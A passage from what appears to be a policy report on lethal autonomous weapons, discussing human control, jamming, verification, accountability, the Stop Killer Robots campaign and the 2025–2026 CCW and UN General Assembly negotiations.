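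The drone is a harder case because every purpose applies and they call for different kinds of human control. It might mistake a farmer for a fighter, or attack a soldier who is trying to surrender. Safety would require a person to judge each target during validation, provided that people do catch the drone's errors. Responsibility might require only a named commander before launch. Dignity, on the view that no machine should decide to kill, would require a person to judge each target just before the strike. If a treaty required only "human control", an army could name a commander and claim to comply, even if the governments that wrote the treaty had meant that a person must approve every strike.

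These answers depend on the target, the surroundings and the time available, not on whether the weapon uses AI. The Goalkeeper has no AI, and a drone that used a fixed rule to attack any warm, moving object would raise all the same problems. The ICRC notes that autonomous weapons already attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns of a trend towards looser limits on where armies use such weapons and against which targets, which would move practice from the Goalkeeper's situation towards the drone's.

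### Why jamming rewards autonomy

A person can approve a drone's target just before the strike only if the drone has a working connection to its operator. Troels Boe, an adviser to Denmark's technology ambassador in Silicon Valley, explained why that connection is a weakness. He was talking about cheap commercial drones and the security of sites in cities, but the same mechanism applies to LAWS.

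*Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's report on technology, sets out his reasoning. The main countermeasure against drones is jamming, which disrupts the radio signals between a drone and its operator. A drone that navigates with a stored map of the terrain continues to its destination without those signals. Jamming is less effective against drones that can do more by themselves, so people who expect jamming have a direct incentive to build more autonomous drones.

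Boe's example involves navigation, and flying to a programmed destination is not selecting a target. But the same incentive applies to target selection. If jamming cuts off the video feed, the operator can no longer approve a strike, so the drone must either abort or select a target on its own. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming will be tempted to let them select targets.

In Davidovic's terms, jamming takes away control and last-minute judgment but leaves intent, because the commander sets the mission before launch. A treaty that required approval of each strike would therefore be hardest to obey where jamming is heaviest. IHL forbids many militarily useful things, so this isn't a reason to reject such a treaty, but it suggests that governments could not count on voluntary restraint for long.

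### Unreliable systems and missing signatures

David Sully, the chief executive of Advai, questioned the reliability of AI systems and said they are difficult to police. UN News quotes him as saying, "We see these systems fail all the time", and he added that making them go wrong is easier than people sometimes think. Advai is a testing company, so it benefits when customers worry about failures, and AI has advanced a great deal since March 2025. His complaint about principles such as fairness and robustness is less likely to become outdated. He said they describe how adoption should look but don't show developers how to achieve it, and that nobody has yet worked out what robustness means for a given system.

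His colleague Ben Fawcett divided technical validation into parts that require different methods. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as its maker claims, robustness testing checks whether it can handle inputs unlike its training data, and security testing checks whether it resists deliberate attack. For example, a drone might recognize tanks on a test range but fail when snow covers them or when an enemy disguises a truck as a tank. Kerstin Vignard and Jane Pinelis of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory added that evidence from one setting does not apply to another. A treaty therefore could not rely on a single certificate for a weapon that armies use in different places.

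Sully also said that technical courses teach far more people to build AI systems than to break them, so the organizations that buy and oversee these systems often cannot check what developers tell them. Afina and Mannsperger point out that without such checks, there is no meaningful governance of a system's reliability. Even a government that wanted to follow the rules would have this problem.

Checking on other governments is even harder. Sully once worked for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors for nuclear tests. He said that AI-guided weapons lack the forensic signatures that nuclear arms have, and he called policing any international regulation "a huge, huge obstacle" that nobody wants to address.

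In a five-minute talk, Joon Baek of Columbia University explained why compliance is harder to verify for AI than for nuclear testing. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from its physical effects, without the tester's cooperation. But outsiders can't confirm that AI is in use just by seeing a machine behave intelligently or finding hardware that could run it. Inspectors would need source code, training data and operational logs. In Afina and Mannsperger's summary, this would be far more intrusive than existing arms control.

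LAWS make this worse, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval might select its own targets after a change of settings. Inspecting the drone before the change would reveal little about how it operates afterward. Even video of an attack may not show whether a person approved it.

Baek thought chips offered the best prospects for enforcement because they have serial numbers, come from few manufacturers and already fall under export controls. Tracking chips could help enforce limits on large AI systems. It seems less promising for autonomous weapons, since counting chips does not show whether a human approves each strike, and a weapon like the Goalkeeper doesn't run on AI.

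Baek argued that states must build trust before they can verify anything, while China's ambassador, Shen Jian, blamed export controls for much of the mistrust. If both are right, export controls, the most practical tool for verification, damage the trust that verification needs. Baek proposed starting with confidence-building measures. Nuclear rivals had hotlines and regular talks despite deep suspicion, so this is not hopeless, but it would take time.

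A ban could still be worth having without inspections. International humanitarian law depends largely on military training, domestic courts and the fear of exposure, and it restrains some armies even though nobody inspects them in advance. Sully's objection is strongest against a treaty that states would join only if they could be sure their rivals were complying.

### Who answers for civilian harm

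If nobody can check a weapon before an attack, investigators can still try to reconstruct what happened afterwards. Drexx Laggui, of the Philippines' Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, said they might start with the purchase documents, then examine test results, records of known faults, training data and source code.

Laggui saw two obstacles: armies classify much of this material, and complex AI systems can produce so many logs that investigators would need other AI systems to read them. Afina and Mannsperger conclude that accountability requires explainability, meaning that people can find out how a system reached a result. Their conclusion is persuasive for cases that depend on the system's reasoning, but investigators would not need explainability to establish that a commander had launched a drone known to be faulty.

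During Davidovic's talk, the audience answered a live poll about a scenario in which AI-enabled targeting harms civilians. Participants thought responsibility would most likely lie with more than one actor. This fits Afina and Mannsperger's view that accountability runs from design and testing through to procurement and use. The poll is weak evidence of wider opinion, though, because people who attend a conference on AI ethics are not a representative sample, and Afina and Mannsperger give neither the vote counts nor the details of the scenario.

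They deny that sharing responsibility in this way is a means of evading it, but it could become one. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, a company on the panel of technology leaders, pointed out that a developer may bear no formal responsibility when a state adapts its civilian product for war. He also worried that commanders may lose track of what several AI systems from different makers are doing together. The commander could then blame the software, the developer could blame the army's changes, and each might be partly right. To prevent this, a rule would have to assign specific duties to the developer, the buyer and the commander before anyone used the weapon.

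## What has Stop Killer Robots argued, and what became of the treaty talks?

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty on LAWS, is not on the speaker lists UNIDIR published for the 2025 and 2026 conferences. Its members may still have sat in the audience or shown posters, as the conference pages do not name the poster presenters. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, announced that its senior researcher Branka Marijan would attend in 2025, but she is not listed as a speaker.

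The absence proves little about either side's intentions, since the campaign may not have answered UNIDIR's open call for proposals. The campaign does speak at events alongside arms companies. Digital Watch's *Pre 10*, a record of a 2025 session on regulating autonomous weapons, lists representatives of the campaign and Helsing, a defence technology company that also had a speaker at UNIDIR's 2026 conference.

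The ICRC had a small part in 2025, when Alexi Drew introduced the session on life cycle management, but it does not appear on the 2026 list. Other non-profit groups mostly spoke on subjects not closely related to a treaty. In 2026 UNIDIR put Samuel Jones of the Heartland Initiative on a panel about investors and Edward Tsoi of AI Safety Asia on one about AI and other fields of disarmament. Ashlie Robinson of the Jamaica Artificial Intelligence Association spoke about the threat that badly governed military AI poses to small island states.

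Denise Garcia and Thompson Chengeta, both academics, spoke in 2025 as members of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. UNIDIR listed them under their universities and mentioned no tie to the campaign, but that doesn't show whether either had one. Chengeta also spoke on ethics at the UN's consultations in New York that May, again under his university's name, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

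### The campaign's case

Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and has more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries. In a speech in New York on 12 May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked for a treaty that would ensure meaningful human control over all weapons systems and ban both those that nobody can properly control and those that target people.

The campaign bases its demand to ban weapons that target people largely on what it calls digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. It argues that an autonomous weapon senses a person as a collection of data points, and that no machine can recognise a human being as human or respect that person's dignity. It also argues that biased data would make such weapons harm marginalised groups disproportionately.

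An army could at least partly answer the objection about bias with better data and test results, but not the one about dignity, which would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. The dignity objection also applies to much more than autonomous weapons. Software that ranks people as targets from their phone records treats them as data even if an officer approves each strike, and the campaign says that digital dehumanisation is already contributing to serious harm in war. A ban on weapons that select people by themselves would not cover that software.

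The ban would also need a careful definition. The Goalkeeper gun fires at missiles, so the ban would not cover it, and the rules on human control would apply instead. A drone that targets trucks is harder to classify, because its sensors detect vehicles but its explosives kill the drivers.

Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots presented the civil society annex of the Secretary-General's 2024 report to governments in New York. She passed on Amnesty International's argument that a ban on autonomous systems that target people would in effect keep such systems out of police work, because police weapons apply force almost entirely to people. In *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report*, van Rooijen (2025) also described voluntary norms as possibly useful interim steps that are "not enough". Her speech was partly advocacy, as she counted the need for a binding treaty among the principles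 common to all the contributors just after saying that industry's views varied.

The campaign judges conferences outside the formal talks by whether they help to produce a treaty. In another New York speech, Stop Killer Robots (2025) praised Austria's 2024 conference "Humanity at the Crossroads" and the declarations of Latin American, Caribbean and West African states for building political support and taking the subject beyond the CCW. The speech did not mention UNIDIR's conference, held six weeks earlier. By the campaign's standard, a meeting that covers all of military AI and adopts no declaration is less useful, though the campaign has not said so.

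### Whether new law is needed

Russia rejects the campaign's starting point. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, its delegate said that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He expected LAWS to reduce some of the harm of war. He called human control important for complying with IHL, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

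The United States also thinks nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. In a paper of 4 November 2026, it argued for a non-binding text on more practical grounds, saying that states could revise it as technology and military practice changed and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarizes the paper.

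Austria answered at the September meeting that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". This is a good reply to Russia, because a duty that each government defines for itself restrains very little. The US argument is harder to dismiss, because a treaty with detailed technical requirements could become outdated quickly. A rule against targeting people would stay relevant longer, since it doesn't depend on how the weapon works.

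Singapore separately objected that a premature legally binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using LAWS stayed out, though its delegate called such an instrument the "gold standard" for many. South Korea also wanted all the major states in the process. India warned against stigmatizing new technologies and creating parallel sets of rules.

This worries some governments because a protocol binds only the states that join it. Japan, for example, could accept limits that did not apply to China, North Korea or Russia. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part.

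Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper for governments, replies that the states that "still value international law" should go ahead without the others. It argues that this would protect civilians and existing norms, and show that making rules still works. This does not really answer Singapore, because the main producers would remain free to build the weapons. The campaign's better argument is that waiting also does harm, since armies are already using such weapons and more than a decade of talks has not persuaded the holdouts.

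Supporters of early action can cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited a weapon before anyone had used it in war and had 111 parties by May 2026. But states negotiated that protocol within the CCW, with the military powers taking part, so it is not much of a precedent for acting without them.

The campaign also proposed a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (65 of 128) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. In September, Panama also suggested looking at this option. The campaign did not say whether such a conference would adopt a text by vote or by consensus.

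Russia has tried to limit what campaigners can say inside the CCW. At the opening of the same September meeting, its delegate argued that the rules of procedure give non-governmental groups no automatic right to speak in plenary. The United Nations transcript shows that he accepted their participation on that occasion, provided they kept to their specialist subjects and made no accusations against states.

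### The consultations in New York

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 countries abstaining. Ninety-six countries attended the consultations held under the resolution on 12–13 May 2025, the Assembly's first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), at least two dozen of them had not joined the CCW. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, so it was an interested party.

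The wider membership changed what governments talked about. Algeria said that removing human judgment from decisions to use lethal force challenged the right to life, and El Salvador and Ireland raised similar human rights concerns. Austria, Costa Rica and others asked who would be legally responsible for a machine's unlawful attack.

UNIDIR researcher Shimona Mohan, who had moderated the panel on the human element at the 2025 conference, spoke in the session on technology, and her colleague Ioana Puscas spoke in the session on security. Stop Killer Robots asked governments to meet again under the Assembly and to pass a more ambitious resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026.

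### What the expert group agreed

The GGE continued to work on the rolling text, in den Bosch's draft. The 18 December version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), provisionally characterized a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts agreed that no part of the text would have consensus until all of it did.

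States adopted the final report of the talks on 4 September 2026. It keeps the words "lethal" and "identify", which states had argued over for years, and excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. An ordinary guided missile fired at a chosen tank would therefore not count as an autonomous weapon.

The wording on human control also changed. In den Bosch's 2025 background paper for the group was on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Reaching Critical Will reported that one delegation at a January 2026 consultation wanted to prohibit systems that allowed neither such judgement and control nor meaningful human control. In the final text, states agreed that "control and human judgment" are needed to uphold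 the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate noted that people can exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly.

Applying Davidovic's questions to the final wording helps show that the purpose of human control is legal compliance rather than dignity, and that indirect control could leave the choice of an individual target to the machine. The campaign had warned in August that emphasizing compliance could push the broader idea of meaningful human control into the background, and the final wording has done so.

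The report lists some practical measures. States should use LAWS under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting a machine too readily. They cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. These limits could significantly constrain a drone that searches for targets over a town, although the report does not specify how large an area or how long a mission is acceptable.

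Several stronger provisions were removed. Ireland's delegate said the draft of 5 June 2026 had recognized the need for LAWS to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and had covered ethical perspectives and legal reviews of modified weapons. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for a human to authorize significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed a few unnamed delegations that had demanded major changes at the last minute.

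In den Bosch still called the report "a monumental result", and the United States praised its treatment of human control. The ICRC (2026) had told the group in August that the draft fulfilled the mandate but that a treaty would need more. In September its delegate called the final report a "missed opportunity" because it mostly restated general principles of IHL and gave developers and users little specific guidance. The report also lacked bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. The ICRC nevertheless considered the text good enough to start negotiations, as did Austria, Brazil and Norway.

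### The October vote and the November decision

Pressure for negotiations grew before the Review Conference. In August, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their call for binding rules and said the conference offered "the clearest path available" towards them, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In early September, Brazil called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did so for the CCW's African parties.

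On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The United States and Israel had not voted against the 2024 resolution, 79/62.

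The vote could not bind the CCW, where governments were considering several mandates for the GGE. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the conference's committee on LAWS, proposed allowing two years.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
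| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven treaty supporters | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The Review Conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, though Jurist, a legal news site, dates its outcome to the 21st. The parties endorsed the GGE's elements and told the group to draft an instrument by consensus. By 2028 the group must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which covered only elements. But the experts now have to draft rules without knowing whether they will become law, and a government might accept strict wording in a guideline that it would refuse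 in a treaty.

Accounts of who blocked a treaty mandate differ in emphasis. Jurist blames opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and says Russia raised procedural objections while the United States argued for voluntary norms. Løvold's report on the conference gives Russia the more active role, attributing to it the refusals over the agenda and the word "negotiate". According to 日本時事新聞, the final document confirms that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure but does not identify who objected or why.

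These accounts are compatible. Russia seems to have done most of the visible blocking, while the United States had put its opposition in writing beforehand. Neither got everything it wanted. The United States had asked for five years and a text non-binding from the start, and Russia had wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. They were not alone, since Israel had voted against the October resolution and India had asked in September for the group to continue its deliberations.

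Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate at once, but was encouraged that a large majority had wanted to. Stop Killer Robots criticized the mandate as diluted and said it delays a ban on weapons that target people. Before the conference, the campaign had called any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, or specified no outcome, "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". The parties adopted such a mandate, so by the campaign's own test its supporters now have reason to try Article 8 or another forum.

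The GGE will next meet on 1–5 March 2027, and again from 30 August to 3 September.

### Why the counts of supporters differ

In May 2025, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots both said that more than 120 states favoured a treaty. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots put the number at 130. Three months later it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count from the middle of the Review Conference.

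The totals count different things, so the gap does not mean that 32 governments changed their minds. The larger totals include every country that has expressed support over the years, even some that never joined the CCW. The figure of 98 describes positions at one conference, before it had finished. It may also be looser in one respect, because Jurist describes it as including states that were only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

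The resolution that received 163 votes in October asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding, so a government could vote for it and still oppose a treaty. The campaign also counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, one more than the 65 needed to convene a conference under Article 8. But states willing to negotiate on that text may not be willing to bypass Russia and the United States. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks outside the CCW.

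The campaign's statements cited here do not mention the UNIDIR conference, and neither do the delegates in the September 2026 debate on LAWS or the press accounts of the November decision. The talks have produced many other documents, some of which may mention it.
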